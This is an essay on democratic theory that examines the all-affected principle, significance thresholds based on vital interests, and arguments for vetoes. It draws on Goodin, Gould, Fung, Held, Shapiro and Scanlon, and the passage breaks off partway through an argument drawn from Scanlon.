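# Significance thresholds and vetoes for vital interests under the all-affected principle

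## The all-affected principle and the problem of including everyone

The all-affected principle is the view, in democratic theory, that a person should have a say in a decision if it affects their interests. Some versions add "and only if", which denies a say to anyone whose interests the decision does not affect. People appeal to the principle, often without knowing its name, when they complain that islanders facing rising seas have no vote on the emissions of large industrial states, or argue that a government should not tax people who cannot vote for it. The principle's weakness is that, read literally, it gives nearly everyone a say in nearly every decision.

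### From Roman guardians to Robert Dahl

The idea is much older than modern democracy, and it began as something close to a veto. Under a Roman law of 531, issued by the emperor Justinian, when a ward had several guardians, they all had to agree to end the joint guardianship, on the ground that what touches all alike needs the approval of all. The Latin phrase *quod omnes tangit*, "what touches all", comes from this law. "All" meant a few named people whose rights another part of the law had already settled.

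Medieval lawyers extended the phrase to public matters, such as extraordinary taxes for the defence of the realm, but weakened it because one absent party, for example someone away on crusade, could hold up a case indefinitely. The English jurist Bracton's version dropped the requirement that everyone approve. A court had only to summon everyone concerned and let them speak. This replaced the power to block with a right to be heard, and anyone who wants to restore that power has to deal with the same worry about obstruction.

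The modern wording goes back to the American political scientist Robert Dahl, who proposed in 1970 that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to take part in that government (Fung and Gray 2024, *The All-Affected Principle*). He thought this was very likely the best general principle of inclusion available, but he quickly raised problems with it. Schools and zoning affect residents of the same city differently, so he asked whether some residents should vote on one and not the other. He also asked whether people who pay more tax should have more influence. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that his people ought to vote in United States elections, given the effects of those elections on his country. Fung and Gray suspect that some of these supposed absurdities are merits, since trade, pollution and migration cross borders anyway.

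### The boundary problem

Theorists took up the principle because it promised to solve the boundary problem, the question of who belongs to the group entitled to decide democratically. As Lagerspetz (2015) explains in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, a vote cannot answer this question, because someone would first have to settle who may vote, and a vote on that would need another electorate, and so on without end.

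The problem is also practical. *Democracy for the 21th Century* (2015) uses the example of Northern Ireland to raise the question of which constituency should approve a settlement of the conflict. The voters of Northern Ireland, the United Kingdom and the whole island of Ireland are three different electorates, and they might disagree.

The philosopher Robert Goodin rejects one way out, which is to take existing communities as given and ask only how they govern themselves. In *Democratically Binding* (2011), he points out that a community in which one person in a thousand has the vote would then be no worse, on democratic grounds, than one in which every adult has it. The all-affected principle avoids that result because it starts from people's interests, which exist independently of any border.

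### How the electorate grows

Koenig-Archibugi (2016), in *How to diagnose democratic deficits in global politics*, reconstructs Goodin's 2007 argument for a very large electorate. In an invented case that illustrates the argument, a town needs a landfill and has two possible sites, one to the north and one to the south. The neighbours of the chosen site will have to live with the smell and the lorries, while those of the other site will notice nothing.

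The simplest reading of the all-affected principle gives a say only to the people whom the decision actually affects. No electorate fits this rule when a landfill must go near either the northern or the southern neighbours. If only the southerners vote, they will put it in the north, so the northerners should have been voting. The same problem arises in reverse if only the northerners vote. If both groups vote, one of them will turn out to be unaffected and should not have taken part. Lagerspetz makes the point with two people, A and B, and two options that each change the situation of only one of them. Who is affected depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who the voters are, so nobody could draw up the list of voters until the voting was over.

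The solution is to include everyone whom any of the options would affect, so both sets of neighbours vote. This also fits a more sensible idea of a person's stake in a decision, which is how much better or worse her interests fare under one option than under another. A northern neighbour has the same stake in the vote whether or not the landfill ends up next to her home.

But the town could have shipped its waste to a port abroad instead of using either of those two sites, and then people near the port would have had a stake too. Somebody chose the list of options, and that choice is itself a decision with several possible outcomes, so the reasoning that included both sets of neighbours also applies to it. Lagerspetz notes that a dollar or an hour spent on one purpose could have gone to any other, which gives everybody in the world a potential interest in how the town spends its budget. Goodin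 accepts where this reasoning leads. He wrote in 2007 that, in principle, "we should give virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in ...".

Goodin allows one restriction, from people possibly affected to people probably affected, but the landfill example shows that it excludes few people. If the town picks the northern site, the people *actually* affected are the northern neighbours. The southern neighbours also count as *probably* affected, because the southern site would almost certainly have made their lives worse. Villagers far downstream are only *possibly* affected by the landfill, since they suffer only if the lining fails and the leak reaches the river. The restriction still includes them, because Goodin's formula requires only that some possible option would probably affect them, however unlikely anyone is to choose it. Tipping the waste straight into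 the river is such an option, and it would probably harm both the villagers and the people at the foreign port. In 2011 Goodin still held that nearly every decision has some possible outcome that would probably affect just about everyone on earth.

### Is a worldwide electorate harmless?

Goodin argues that including people with nothing at stake does no harm if everyone votes purely on their interests, because those people will vote at random and their votes will cancel out. Lagerspetz tests this argument with an example of a thousand people who are affected by a decision and a million who are not.

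Even if the million vote at random, as Goodin assumes, their votes are unlikely to cancel exactly. Each random vote moves the margin by one in either direction, so a million of them produce a margin that averages zero but has a standard deviation of 1,000 (the square root of a million). The thousand, voting as a block, add a margin of 1,000, so they would win about 84 percent of the time. If the million lean even slightly against them, say by 50.1 to 49.9 percent, the expected margin against them is 2,000 and the thousand will usually lose. Lagerspetz says that, strictly, people with no interest in the matter would stay at home, which would rescue Goodin's conclusion. But real voters turn out anyway, moved by trivial or mistaken interests, old prejudices, or views about how their neighbours should live. Goodin grants that non-random votes would be a cause for concern, but they seem to be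 the normal case, and they hurt the people the principle was supposed to protect.

Some theorists therefore adopt the rival all-subjected principle, which gives a say to the people whom a government binds by its laws or coerces, regardless of how their interests are affected. Goodin (2024) observes in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* that this would not bring back the purely national electorate, since states also claim authority over foreigners abroad who counterfeit their currency or plan terrorist attacks.

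Koenig-Archibugi keeps Goodin's principle but argues that its results are less sweeping than they look, because earlier decisions narrow later ones. His case is child labour policy in India. Once governments and international bodies had defined the problem, put the International Labour Organization in charge and designed a project, the people carrying it out in a village had few options left, and a researcher could identify whom those options affected. In the same way, a national ban on exporting waste would remove the foreign port from the town's options. This is a good reply for villages and towns, but somebody still has to include the large electorate in the earlier decision. The reply also requires that the earlier decision be binding, so it doesn't narrow the agenda of a state that nobody can bind.

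Goodin concedes that a worldwide vote on everything is impractical. As the next best option, he suggests a limited world government that would hear appeals from people harmed by states in which they have no vote or, failing that, international law that requires those states to compensate them. Lagerspetz doubts that the principle can guide the choice of a substitute. If all of humanity cannot decide a matter, it does not follow that a state should decide it rather than a town, because the reasons against the largest group may also count against the next largest. Boundaries are still needed, and the principle as Goodin reads it does not provide them.

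### Three ways to limit it

Under the expansive reading, a villager who might lose her drinking water and a distant taxpayer who might lose a cent are equally entitled to a vote. There are three main ways to account for differences in how much people are affected.

Stakes-weighted voting includes everyone and weights each person's vote in proportion to her stake. The taxpayer may vote, but her vote counts for very little. Fung and Gray consider proportional influence the more natural reading of the principle, though harder to put into practice than one person, one vote.

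A significance threshold is the level of effect on a person's interests below which she has no say in a decision. In the simplest version, everyone above it has one equal vote. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, think any full version of the principle must answer several questions, including whether to count any interest or only especially significant ones. Lagerspetz includes the phrase "in a significant way" in his definition. Warren (2024), in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, ties inclusion to essential interests in self-development and self-determination. A stricter threshold would admit only people whose vital interests are at stake. These are interests so basic that their loss ruins a life, such as survival, subsistence or bodily security, though accounts differ on which interests qualify.

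The size of an effect cannot by itself settle who should have a say. Valentini (2024), in *Who Should Decide?*, repeats Robert Nozick's example of a rejected suitor, who may be devastated but still has no right to a say in whom someone else marries. Defenders of the principle answer that it operates only within the limits of individual rights. Valentini replies that the rights and other values then explain who should decide, and that the principle is more useful as a reminder to take people's interests into account. A threshold can answer part of this objection if it specifies which kinds of interest count as well as how badly a decision must damage them, but it would still need a separate account of which decisions a person is entitled to make alone.

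The last device gives the people above the threshold a veto, so they can stop the decision as well as vote on it. An absolute veto stops a decision for good, while a suspensive veto halts it for a time and forces the other side to reconsider or negotiate. In the landfill case, villagers with an absolute veto could rule out the northern site. With a suspensive veto, they could hold up the work until the town had, for example, looked at a better lining.

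A threshold determines who is included in a decision, while a veto is a power that those included may or may not have. The two are easily confused because proposals to protect vital interests often include both. A school's parent-teacher association has something like a threshold. Fung and Gray note that membership is normally open to parents and teachers, who presumably have more at stake than the rest of the neighbourhood. But members have no veto and can be outvoted. The Roman guardians did have a veto, but it didn't depend on how much was at stake for them. Each could block the end of the guardianship because he held the office, whether or not the matter affected him seriously.

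An argument for a high threshold does not by itself justify a veto. Someone could hold that only people in danger of losing their homes should decide about a dam, and still want them to decide by majority vote. A veto with no threshold, combined with Goodin's reading of who is affected, would let any person on earth block almost any decision.

The choice between these devices matters most to people who have a great deal at stake in the decisions of a state that gives them no vote. The extreme case is a hypothetical state with decisive AI, meaning AI that would let it prevail over all other states. Such a state could put the survival or subsistence of people everywhere at risk, and most of them would be foreigners, since even the most populous country holds less than a fifth of humanity. It would also be strong enough to ignore a vote it lost or a veto it disliked, so it is unclear which device,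 if any, could protect foreigners from it.

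## Which interests count and how gravely they must be threatened

A threshold that admits only people whose vital interests are at stake needs a way to tell which interests are vital and a rule for when a risk to them is enough. For example, villagers downstream of a town's landfill don't know whether they will lose their drinking water, only that the landfill's lining might fail. Theorists who have proposed thresholds have thought hard about which interests count but have mostly left the question of risk open.

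### Four ways to pick out the interests

The political theorist Ian Shapiro ties a person's claim to a say in decisions to what he calls basic interests. Roughly, these are the things people need to grow into independent agents and survive as such in the world they are likely to live in. Food and physical safety qualify, and so does schooling, at least in a society where an adult who can't read can't manage her own affairs. What meets this test therefore varies with time and place.

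Another measure is human rights. In *Globalizing Democracy and Human Rights*, the philosopher Carol Gould (2004) thinks members of a state, firm or association should have a say because they take part in a common activity with shared aims, however little a particular decision affects them. Outsiders have a claim when a decision affects the basic freedom, needs or central interests that human rights protect. Gould includes economic and social rights, so a decision counts if it takes away people's chance to earn their subsistence or threatens their persons or civil rights.

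Gould (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle and Labor Rights*, puts basic human rights first, meaning the conditions for any human activity at all. She calls the conditions for a person's further flourishing nonbasic but still essential rights. The newer wording also covers people whom a decision would "prospectively" affect, so they can claim a say before the damage occurs.

Archon Fung (2013), in *The Principle of Affected Interests*, sets a lower threshold. He argues that a person should be able to influence an organisation if, and only if, it makes decisions that regularly or deeply affect her important interests. Because only a series of decisions can affect someone regularly, he applies the test to organisations rather than single votes. A school board in Sacramento, California, does not regularly affect people in Massachusetts, but a multinational company regularly affects its workers,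 its customers and some people who live near its suppliers. Fung names human rights, health, livelihood and children's education as obviously important interests, but admits he has not settled which interests are important enough. He comes closest to ranking interests when he compares a same-sex couple who want to marry with a stranger who is offended by the idea. He suggests that the couple's interest in a lasting partnership is more fundamental than the stranger's interest in not being offended.

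David Held (2005), in *Principles of Cosmopolitanism Order*, counts people as significantly affected when decisions and forces bear on their capacity to meet their vital needs. Serious harm occurs when people's most urgent needs go unmet, often with immediate, life-and-death consequences. A lesser harm occurs when people survive but lack the means to act for themselves and take part in the life of their community. In work from the same period, he also grades effects as strong, moderate or weak. Roughly, strong effects threaten health, housing or life itself, moderate ones limit people's ability to take part in economic, cultural and political life, and weak ones change their lifestyle or the goods they can buy.

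### Water, work, language and independence

Theorists agree that losing drinking water is a grave enough threat. For Shapiro and Gould, this is because a villager without it cannot survive as an agent of any kind. For Fung, the loss is a deep effect on her health even if the town pollutes the river only once, and for Held it is serious harm. The only doubt is whether the threat remains if the town provides a substitute, such as clean water delivered by lorry every day. The villager can still drink, but she now depends on the deliveries. Gould's 2024 wording covers this case fairly well because it refers to people's possibilities for fulfilling their rights, and a supply that the town can stop at will is a worse possibility than a clean river.

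The accounts differ slightly on threats to livelihood. In Gould's example, a trade policy on steel would give steelworkers in the countries concerned a right to some input because it would probably affect their livelihood. But losing a job is different from losing the means of subsistence. A steelworker with unemployment pay and a decent chance of other work may keep all her basic rights in Gould's later sense, while a farmer whose only field is flooded for a reservoir may go hungry. Held's levels separate the two cases in the same way, and Shapiro's test would depend on whether each worker can still support herself. Fung would include both, but he counts a generous welfare state as a form of influence over employers, because workers with something to fall back on are harder to exploit. Oddly, then, the steelworker may pass his test and already have the influence it entitles her to.

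The loss of a language is a harder case. Suppose a government closes the schools and broadcasters that use a minority language, and two generations later nobody speaks it, though no one has gone hungry. Gould derives protection for minorities from the cultural rights of individuals, not from rights of groups, so the speakers could have a claim under her earlier, broader test. They probably have none under her later test, because a person can go on living and acting in another language and needs her own only to flourish. On Held's scale the effect looks moderate, at least for older speakers who can no longer follow public life. Fung's word "regularly" supports the speakers' claim, since a school authority shapes its pupils' language every working day, but someone would still have to decide that a language is an important interest. It is awkward for Shapiro that children who switch to the majority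 language may become better able to look after themselves.

A country can also lose its political independence while its people keep everything else. For example, a large state might annex a small one without bloodshed, keep paying its pensions and give its people the vote. Gould gives human rights a certain priority over the self-determination of groups, so the annexation would count only if it damaged some individual right. It plainly would if the annexed people got no vote, since taking part in government is itself a human right. This threatens to make the test circular, because people would get a say on the ground that a decision affects their right to a say. Gould answers that the test is based on the freedom, needs and interests behind the rights, and that democracy and the other human rights both rest on freedom. This answer covers people who have no vote but does little for voters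 who are hopelessly outnumbered.

Other accounts give the annexed people a stronger claim. In *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, Warren understands self-determination to include governing together with others, so the annexation counts even if it makes nobody poorer. The annexed people easily pass Fung's test, because the large state will now regularly affect almost everything in their lives. Held would see at most the lesser kind of harm as long as they can still take part in politics.

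This disagreement matters for the hypothetical state with decisive AI, which could end every other country's independence without affecting anyone's water or wages. Under the narrower tests, nobody abroad would then have lost a vital interest.

Much of the difference between the accounts comes from how much power they give people who meet the threshold. Fung can set a low threshold because it entitles people only to influence, which he understands broadly. In his sense, a worker has influence over a firm's decision about pay if she bargains with her employer, but also if she votes for a politician who raises the minimum wage, if welfare payments make her less dependent on the job, or if she lives in a place where people look down on stingy employers. Giving someone this kind of influence by mistake does the firm little harm, but a mistaken veto could block a hospital. The more power a threshold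 confers, the fewer interests it should cover, and for a veto the defensible list probably starts with survival, subsistence and bodily security. Including independence is harder to justify, because the argument has to be that people who lose it also lose their means of protecting the other interests on the list, which is true of many annexations but not all.

### Severity, probability, baseline and options

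Even a perfect list of vital interests would leave open how badly a decision must threaten one. Suppose a person needs 20 litres of clean water a day. Someone whose supply drops from 200 litres to 100 loses ten times as much water as someone whose supply drops from 25 to 15, but only the second person loses a vital interest. For this kind of threshold, a loss is severe only if it takes a person below the minimum, however large it is. How long the person stays below the minimum also matters, because the town can make up for a two-day interruption with bottled water but cannot make up for a death.

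A floor also treats the same loss the same way in every decision. Lagerspetz points out that significance is partly relative, since a loss of money that seems significant in most decisions seems minor when other people's lives are at stake. A relative threshold would therefore include a person in one decision and exclude her from another even though she stood to lose the same thing in both. With a floor of 20 litres of water a day, her inclusion wouldn't depend on what others stood to lose.

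The theorists give no numerical threshold for how probable an effect must be. Lagerspetz's definition covers people whose interests are "likely" to suffer a significant effect. If "likely" means more likely than not, villagers below a landfill with a one-in-ten chance of leaking have no say, which can't be right when the leak would poison them. Gould's "prospectively" covers them, but it also covers people with a one-in-a-million chance of being poisoned, unless another part of the test excludes them.

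Judging how severe and how probable a harm is requires a baseline, the situation an option is compared with to tell whether it harms someone. One candidate is the status quo. Another is what would happen without the decision, which may be quite different. If a drought will dry up the villagers' river next summer whatever the town does, the town's decision deprives them of one year of water, rather than a lifetime's. A third candidate is what people need or have a right to, whether or not they have ever had it.

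These parts fit together in a simple rule. Let *q*(*x*) be the probability that a person falls below the floor if the decision-maker chooses option *x*, let *b* be the baseline, and let *m* be the smallest increase in risk that counts. The person passes the threshold if

*q*(*x*) − *q*(*b*) ≥ *m*

for at least one option *x* on the table. Say that old mine workings already give the villagers a 2-in-1,000 chance of losing their water for good, and that the northern landfill would raise it to 3 in 1,000. Only the extra 1 in 1,000 counts towards the threshold, since the town is not answerable for the mine.

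The rule's restriction to options "on the table" matters as much as its numbers. Goodin's expansion argument applies equally to vital and small interests, because tipping the waste into the river is always possible. A high floor does not by itself keep the group small, so the rule must also ignore options that nobody is considering. If the town later adds one of them to the list, it has to work out again who passes.

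Fung has a different reply to Goodin: include people when decisions begin to affect them. He imagines two neighbouring towns, A and B, where residents of A could build power plants that send toxins into B. Goodin would therefore include B's residents from the start. Fung would keep the towns separate while neither's decisions affect the other, and give B's residents a claim once A begins to make decisions that affect them. He accepts that who is included then depends on what A decides, but he denies that this makes the principle incoherent. His approach is sensible for an ugly building, because B's residents can object to the next one, but it is a poor rule for toxins, because people who learn from a poisoning that they should have had a say may not be alive for the next decision. A threshold for vital interests therefore has to take account of harms before they occur.

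### A one-in-a-thousand risk of death

Suppose the landfill exposes a villager to a 1-in-1,000 risk of death. Whether she should pass the significance threshold depends on how the rule combines the severity of a harm with its probability, and there are two obvious ways to combine them.

One option is to count expected loss, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose, purely for illustration, that death is a loss of 1,000 points and a spoiled view is a loss of 1 point. If everyone with an expected loss of at least 1 point qualifies, a villager with a 0.001 chance of dying just qualifies, since 1,000 × 0.001 = 1. But a householder who is certain to lose her view also has an expected loss of 1 point, so she qualifies too. An expected-loss rule used alone therefore does not limit who qualifies to people whose vital interests are threatened.

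The alternative is to set separate minimums for severity and probability, and to require people to meet both. A severity minimum of 200 points excludes the householder, as it should. Whether the villager has a say in a decision that may kill her then depends on the probability minimum. She has one if it is 1 in 10,000, but not if it is 1 in 100. The idea of a vital interest doesn't determine which figure is right.

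Separate minimums also produce some strange rankings. With the probability minimum at 1 in 10,000, a shopkeeper who has a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing her livelihood passes with an expected loss of 0.03 points. Her neighbour, who is certain to lose 199 points, fails, although his expected loss is more than six thousand times as large. Any severity minimum will exclude some people who are certain to suffer smaller losses, but it doesn't require admitting the shopkeeper, whose chance of harm is so slight that it is hard to see what she is being protected from.

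A mixed rule does better. It counts only grave losses, those of at least 200 points, and requires an expected loss of at least 1 point from them. The villager passes, but the householder and the shopkeeper fail. The probability needed to pass falls as the loss gets worse, from 1 in 300 for a livelihood to 1 in 1,000 for death, so *m* in the earlier formula is smaller for graver losses. This seems the most defensible version, though someone still has to choose the 1 and the 200.

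Any rule that assesses decisions one at a time allows a decision-maker, through carelessness or design, to impose a large risk on someone in small parts without ever having to admit her. Suppose a state approves twenty projects, each with an independent 1-in-2,000 risk of killing the same villager. Each project's expected loss is half a point, too little to admit her, but together they give her just under a 1-in-100 chance of dying, an expected loss nearly ten times the threshold. Fung's idea of looking at what an organisation does regularly solves this problem. It would be enough to add up the risks that one state or company imposes on one person over a period of years, and to admit her when the total reaches the threshold.

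### Is the cut-off arbitrary?

The mixed rule gives a say to the villager with a 1-in-1,000 risk of death but not to a man a little further from the river whose risk is 1 in 1,050. Their situations are practically the same, so it looks unfair to treat them so differently.

The usual reply is that all legal lines do this. A person can vote on her eighteenth birthday but not the day before, and few people conclude that there should be no voting age. Having a line may be reasonable even if no one can show exactly where it belongs. The comparison isn't perfect, because the seventeen-year-old will get her vote within a year, whereas the man by the river may never get his.

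Reducing the difference in power between people just above and just below the threshold helps more. Gould describes a range of powers. Affected people may have their interests considered by decision-makers, be heard directly, participate in proportion to how much a decision affects them, or sometimes have a fully equal say. In *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, claims to inclusion also grow in proportion to the damage to essential interests. Lagerspetz rejects the principle as a basis for equal voting, but still thinks that a significant effect on someone's life usually gives her some right to be heard. This may mean a right to be informed and consulted, to bring a complaint or a lawsuit, or to have a decision reconsidered. The man by the river could have all of these rights without having the same power over the decision as the villager.

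A veto still gives the people who hold it much more power than those just below the threshold, since a person can either stop the landfill or can't. But the harm to those below is smaller than it looks, because the same leak threatens both neighbours, and if the villager blocks the landfill, she protects the man as well. The main risk to him is a separate deal in which the town pays her to move, or pipes clean water to her house alone, and then builds the landfill. A rule that let her lift her veto only in return for measures that cover everyone exposed to the same danger would remove most of that risk.

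### Many small losses

A threshold also excludes losses that are small for each person but large in total. If moving the landfill would cost a million taxpayers £10 each, they would lose £10 million in total, but none of them would lose enough to come near the threshold.

These taxpayers already have votes. A vital-interests threshold is alarming only when it replaces citizenship as the basis for voting. Lagerspetz notes that most decisions in a modern democracy affect particular groups, such as farmers, the elderly or workers in one industry. If a strict threshold were the only route to a vote, most citizens would have no vote on most decisions. Gould avoids this by applying the test to outsiders and basing community members' equal rights on other grounds. Foreigners with small stakes do lose out, since they get at most a hearing, but that seems tolerable when the stake is £10.

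Ignoring small stakes is much less tolerable when the stake is a small risk of death. Suppose a factory exposes a million people abroad to a 1-in-2,000 risk each. Under the mixed rule, none of them passes, though about 500 will probably die. If the same factory were certain to kill one named person, that person would pass. A test applied to each person separately does not count the 500 expected deaths, because nobody knows yet who will die.

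The natural repair is to let a group pass when a decision will almost certainly kill some of its members, even if no one can say which. This rule needs its own minimum, perhaps a number of expected deaths, because a new motorway, a vaccination campaign and a change in the speed limit will each almost certainly cause at least one death, and large groups would otherwise pass on nearly everything. The minimum will again be open to the complaint that the line is arbitrary, but the repaired test is still better than one that treats 500 deaths as a threat to nobody's vital interest.

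Language loss raises a related difficulty. When a single village school switches to the majority language, each family loses very little, and how much it loses depends heavily on what the other families do. The language disappears anyway. No individual, identified or not, suffers a grave loss, so a rule about expected deaths or livelihoods won't help. Anyone who thinks the speakers should have more than a hearing has to treat the language's survival as something they can lose together, and Gould's preference for individual rights makes that harder to argue.

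### Who counts as harmed?

The baseline causes more trouble than the cut-off, because changing it can turn the harmed party into the beneficiary. In the steel example, foreign steelworkers stand to lose their jobs if a country with free trade in steel introduces a tariff, while domestic steelworkers stand to lose theirs if the country lifts an existing one. With the status quo as the baseline, only one of these groups can meet the threshold, and which one depends on whether the tariff is already in place. Gould speaks of steelworkers in all the countries or regions under discussion, which suggests that both groups have a claim, and that seems the fairer view.

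Using the status quo as the baseline for harm also favours people who are comfortable now. A regional government might decide not to build a pipeline to a village that has never had more than 10 litres of water a person. Compared with the status quo, the decision harms no one, even though it keeps the villagers below the floor.

Held and Gould both have reasons to reject that result. Held counts harm from failing to meet urgent needs as serious harm, so a person can be seriously harmed without having been better off before. Gould argues that human rights require people to build institutions that provide for those rights, not only to refrain from violating them. Both views support a baseline of need, and the village without a pipeline meets the threshold on that baseline.

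The objection to a baseline of need is that it includes a great many people, since almost any public budget could have bought clean water for somebody. Lagerspetz thinks it clear that only negative effects create rights to participate, which would exclude people whom a decision merely fails to help. But he also sees that "harm" must then be defined to exclude trivial losses and the distress of people who dislike how their neighbours live, without letting officials tell everyone what is good for them. Gould insists that decision-makers hear from affected people rather than simply imagine their needs, which gives some protection against such officials.

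The rule may not need a baseline. A stake is a difference between options, so the rule could compare every pair of options under consideration and admit anyone whose risk of being below the floor differs by at least *m* in at least one pair. Both groups of steelworkers pass if losing their jobs would put them below the floor. The village without water passes if the government is really considering the pipeline, but not if the pipeline is merely conceivable. This handles the cases better than any single baseline does.

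Comparing options causes a problem when the people who pass the test get a veto as well as a vote. One group of steelworkers could block the tariff and the other could block its removal, so whichever law was already in force would remain, and the status quo would again be the baseline. Comparing options is therefore the better method for deciding who should be heard or who should vote, but vetoes still raise the question of which baseline to use, because some default must apply when someone uses one.

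### When everyone passes

All of this assumes that a decision gravely threatens some people and not others. Suppose instead that a government is considering an experiment with a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing everyone on earth. Each of about eight billion people would face the same risk as the villager by the landfill, with the same expected loss of 1 point, so if she passes the significance threshold, they all do.

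Raising the minimum enough to exclude eight billion people would also exclude the villager, leaving no one with a say in a decision expected to cause eight million deaths. The rule also cannot exclude people on the ground that there are too many of them. Gould quotes two earlier tests from Held, one for how many people a problem significantly affects and one for how severely it affects them. Only the second measures a person's claim. The number of people affected is a reason to make the decision at a higher level of government, and a strong one when eight billion are affected.

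The threshold therefore leads to Goodin's worldwide electorate, but only for the few decisions that might kill everyone. Gould, who objects to a worldwide electorate for all issues, allows that it might suit truly global concerns such as climate change. She adds that the all-affected principle lacks a notion of equality unless it extends to the whole world. Equal votes make sense when everyone runs the same risk. But her objection about size still holds, because each person's contribution is minuscule among billions of voters.

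The number of decisions in this class depends on the probability minimum. Almost any large military decision has some tiny chance of ending in a global catastrophe, so without a minimum everyone would pass the threshold on all of them. At odds of one in a billion, a person's expected loss is a millionth of a point, and the mixed rule excludes everyone. But between one in a thousand and one in a billion, estimates for an unprecedented event are little better than guesses. Two honest experts could differ by a factor of a thousand, so whether all of humanity passes could depend on whose estimate is used. The government that wants to run the experiment will often be the one with the data, which is a reason not to let it supply the only estimate.

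Refusing the experiment may be dangerous too, because the experiment might be a step towards stopping a disease that could kill everyone. If the two risks are equal, the choice doesn't change anyone's chance of survival, so nobody's interest in survival meets the threshold. If the risks differ by enough, everyone's interest in survival meets it and favours the safer option. People who vote differently must then either disagree about the figures or care about something besides survival.

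They may well care about something else, because the gains may not be spread as evenly as the risk. If a state took such a risk to obtain decisive AI, its citizens would share the danger with everyone else but might keep most of the benefits. A threshold treats citizens and foreigners alike, because it depends only on whether each person might die and not on what some of them stand to gain.

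## Why a threatened vital interest might justify a veto

Suppose a town has 10,000 voters and its landfill could ruin the only water supply of 40 villagers, who therefore pass the significance threshold. The town could offer the villagers a hearing, an equal vote, a suspensive veto or an absolute veto. In *Inclusion and democracy*, the political philosopher Iris Marion Young (2000) holds that everyone whose basic interests a policy affects should take part in making it. Her principle rules out ignoring the villagers, but it doesn't settle which of these powers they should have.

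A hearing leaves the villagers dependent on the town's goodwill. As Anna Stilz observes in *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle*, a benevolent monarch might let his subjects plead their case and still keep all the power. An equal vote does little more for such a small group. If the townspeople favour the northern site by 51 to 49 percent, a majority of 200, the villagers' 40 votes against it would not change the result. Either kind of veto would give the villagers a power that the town could not simply outvote, so it needs a stronger justification than a vote does.

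### Shapiro's scale of powers

Shapiro would give a person more say the more a decision threatens her basic interests. He wants to reduce domination without having the government run everything. He thinks the people who carry on an activity usually know best how to do it, so officials shouldn't tell a firm how to be efficient or a university whom to promote. But these insiders also have power over other people. The government can limit that power without banning the activity by letting the people at risk delay a decision, appeal against it or sometimes veto it, so that the insiders have to win them over.

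School vouchers give parents public money to spend on private schooling. According to a reader's 2010 notes on the second chapter of Shapiro's book *The State of Democratic Theory*, he would allow vouchers but give the parents who stay with public schools a right to delay or appeal, and "maybe" a veto, if the benefits promised to their children fail to appear.

How strong a say people deserve depends partly on how hard it is for them to leave. A shareholder who dislikes a firm's decisions can sell her shares, but an employee may have nowhere else to go, so the employee has a stronger claim to a say. If leaving is equally hard for everyone and they all have the same interests, Shapiro sees no need for special powers. His example is a healthy population deciding how to ration organ transplants before anyone knows who will need one. An experiment that might kill everyone on earth would fit this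 exception only if its benefits were spread as evenly as its danger.

The kind of interest matters as well as the size of the loss. White South Africans stood to lose more than anyone else from the end of white rule, but Shapiro denies that this entitled them to delay it or appeal against it. Most of what they stood to lose was privilege. Similarly, an employer may have a fortune invested in a firm without having a basic interest at stake.

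Shapiro also thinks that beyond some level of threat, even a right to insist on deliberation is not enough. Presumably the government should then forbid the act outright. An absolute veto would therefore suit only a rather narrow range of threats on his scale, those too grave for a delay but not grave enough for a ban. A town's plan to poison a village's only well seems grave enough for a ban.

Shapiro is just as reluctant to fix a rule in *Democratic Justice*, the title of both a 1999 book and a 2010 lecture. He combines self-government by the people affected with organised opposition and a presumption against hierarchy, but none of these settles who may block which decisions. Kirkus Reviews (1999) quotes his remark that, in setting decision rules, "many choices are dictated by peculiarities of context", and complains that this makes his principles hard to pin down. The complaint is fair,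 so it would be a mistake to read Shapiro as giving a veto to everyone whose basic interests are threatened.

That reading would in any case create a great many vetoes. In her review of the book in The American Prospect, the political philosopher Amy Gutmann lists education, health care, housing, income or paid work, and some say in the workplace among the interests Shapiro wants to secure. Almost any public budget threatens one of these for somebody. Her main objection is that when nothing else would end domination, Shapiro too readily allows governments to impose solutions "from above" without answering to the people concerned. She also faults him for neglecting foreigners on whom the United States dumps toxic waste or drops bombs. His scale depends on a government that has authority over both sides and can make the stronger one wait, and foreigners harmed by a powerful state usually have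 no such government to turn to.

### Losses that small gains cannot outweigh

One moral argument for a veto starts from the idea that some losses are too grave to trade against other people's convenience:

1. No number of small benefits to other people can justify destroying someone's vital interest.
2. A vote can destroy a vital interest for the sake of many small benefits.
3. Nobody should have to submit to a procedure that can do this to her.
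4. Therefore, a person whose vital interest is threatened should have a veto.

The points scale from the landfill example, on which death is a loss of 1,000 points, shows why the opening premise is attractive. If saving £10 is worth 0.02 points to a taxpayer, then 50,000 taxpayers who each save £10 gain 1,000 points in total, and one more taxpayer would make it worthwhile to let someone die. Most people would reject that conclusion, even with five million taxpayers.

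However, people routinely accept small risks of death for small benefits. A large country that allows vans to deliver parcels can be nearly certain that one of them will kill somebody this year, yet hardly anyone wants to ban deliveries. A defender of the premise could limit it to people who face a high risk, but then it would no longer cover a villager with a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying. It seems better to ask who benefits, because the premise is most convincing when one group bears the risk and another gets the benefit. People who run a small risk from delivery vans mostly receive parcels too, whereas the landfill puts the villagers at risk to save the townspeople money.

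It also doesn't help when both sides have vital interests at stake. If disease is spreading and the town has nowhere else to put its waste, the villagers' water has to be weighed against other people's lives rather than £10.

Even if the premises are true, they aren't enough to justify a veto, because a flat ban on ruining people's water would prevent the same loss. But the villagers can waive a veto. They might prefer new houses on a cleaner river to keeping their old ones, and a ban would stop them from making that deal. This is an advantage only if they are in a position to refuse the deal, and a villager who can't feed her children this month may not be.

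### What a person could reasonably reject

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), reaches a similar result by comparing people one at a time. He argues that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for general agreement. Whether someone could reasonably reject a principle depends on how its burden on her compares with the burden the alternatives would place on any other single person.

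In T. M. Scanlon's best-known example, Jones is trapped in a television station's transmitter room and is suffering very painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match that many people are watching. No viewer's disappointment comes close to Jones's pain, so the rescuers must free him at once, however many viewers there are.

Applied to the landfill, the argument for a veto runs as follows:

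1. A decision that gravely harms a person is justified only if it follows a principle that she could not reasonably reject.
2. The villager could reasonably reject a principle that lets a town ruin her water to save each taxpayer £10.
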